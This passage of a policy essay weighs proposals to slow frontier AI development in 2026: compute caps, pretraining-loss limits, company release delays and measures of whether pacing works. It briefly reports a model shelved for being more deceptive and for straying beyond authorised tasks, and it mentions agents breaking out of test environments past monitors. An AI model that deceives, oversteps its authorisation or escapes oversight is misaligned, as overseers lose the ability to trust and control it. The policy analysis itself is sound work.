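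Some critics think rivals will never agree. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, even leaving China aside, because Elon Musk would never take part. Musk has since backed the direction of Amodei's September call, though he gives up nothing by doing so until his own company delays a model.

Competition with China is a harder objection to answer. Amodei himself calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. Two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead if each delayed American developers by the full 90 days, but it would take twelve if each delayed them by only 15. The lead may be shorter than he thinks, since the best Chinese open-weight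 model is only about three months behind the best released American ones. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter export controls on chips while seeking agreement with China. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of verified limits on training.

Slowing AI also doesn't fix weak governance. A ministry that can't test models today won't be able to in 90 days unless someone hires testers. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that most of the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors in OpenAI's framework don't exist yet. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes US legislation as largely stalled, though that may change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies to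 negotiate a pacing framework themselves, with independent checks, because AI was likely to outpace government action. The best counterargument is that companies can use the time even if governments don't. Anthropic says that delaying its next model helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

Delaying AI also harms the people it would have helped in the meantime. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a year's delay lowered the chance of permanently losing AI's benefits by one percentage point, it would be justified only if those benefits were worth more than 100 times what people lost in that year. Someone who expects AI to help people for centuries will easily accept that, but someone who is ill now may not. Patients lose less if hospitals can keep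 adopting existing models during the delay. Pausing the release of new models affects patients more directly.

### Why limits on computing power are not enough

A cap on the computation companies use to train a model, which might seem the easiest limit to set, restrains capability less each year as training becomes more efficient. The same is true of the EU's threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years.

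Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). California's SB 53 uses the same number as its threshold for a frontier model, so it may miss many of the most capable models it was meant to cover, although it also counts computation used for later fine-tuning.

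AI progress also comes from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed to reach the same performance 12-fold, while better model designs and training methods cut it 3.7-fold. A limit on chips would not have stopped developers from choosing better data. These results may not hold for large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many innovations help more as training runs grow, so a cap on large runs would also slow some algorithmic progress.

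Researchers need chips for experiments too, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) therefore proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Companies would log every computing job and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is too easy to cheat, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. Auditors would still have to decide which research counts toward the limit, and a better training method might make a model both safer and more capable.

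Pachocki has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before it is trained on tasks. Companies would agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a cap on computation, this limit would account for gains from better data and algorithms. Kaplan's main reservation is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its model much better at programming.

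### Delays so far

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a new model, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out. Even 47 days is less than OpenAI's average gap between versions.

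| What someone delayed in 2026 | Who decided | Length | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Anthropic's two best models | US government | 19 days | Use of other models |
| A new OpenAI model, after GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests | OpenAI | 17 to 47 days | Work on GPT-6.2 |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks, to January | Research with existing models |
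| Using a new frontier model to improve its successors | Anthropic | 14 days per model | Safety research with it |
| General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | Anthropic | Until it can detect misuse better | Development of stronger models |

The GPT-6.1 case is the best evidence that a failed safety test can stop a release even without a law, but it is weak evidence that pacing can slow AI, since OpenAI had a successor ready within weeks. Pausing releases may not slow development at all. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November, the last of them well ahead of the company's best public model. Delaying pretraining affects development more directly, because it postpones the model itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic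 will extend its pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January.

### Signs that pacing works

If a limit on the pace of AI works, companies' internal models should improve more slowly, as well as the ones they release. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) provides a baseline for internal models. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, a measure of its models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. An effective limit should slow that decline. Progress could also slow because companies ran out of good data, so a slowdown is better evidence that the limit worked if it starts after the limit takes effect and is larger at companies that have to obey it than at those that don't.

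*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three figures that Anthropic has begun to publish and expects coordinated pacing to change: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If that share kept rising while oversight stayed the same, pacing would be failing even if every company observed its waiting periods.

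Slowing AI progress would help little unless safety improved in the time gained. To see whether it had, evaluators could track how often agents broke out of test environments and what share of the attempts monitors caught. They would need permission to publish their results, which companies could otherwise redact, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence. They would also need new tests, because Kinniment and colleagues find that capabilities become harder to measure as they grow.

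The hardest test of a pacing policy would come when a company's best internal model failed a safety requirement while a rival was about to overtake the company. If the company held the model back for months and the rival had to meet the same requirement, the policy would have changed a decision otherwise driven by competition.
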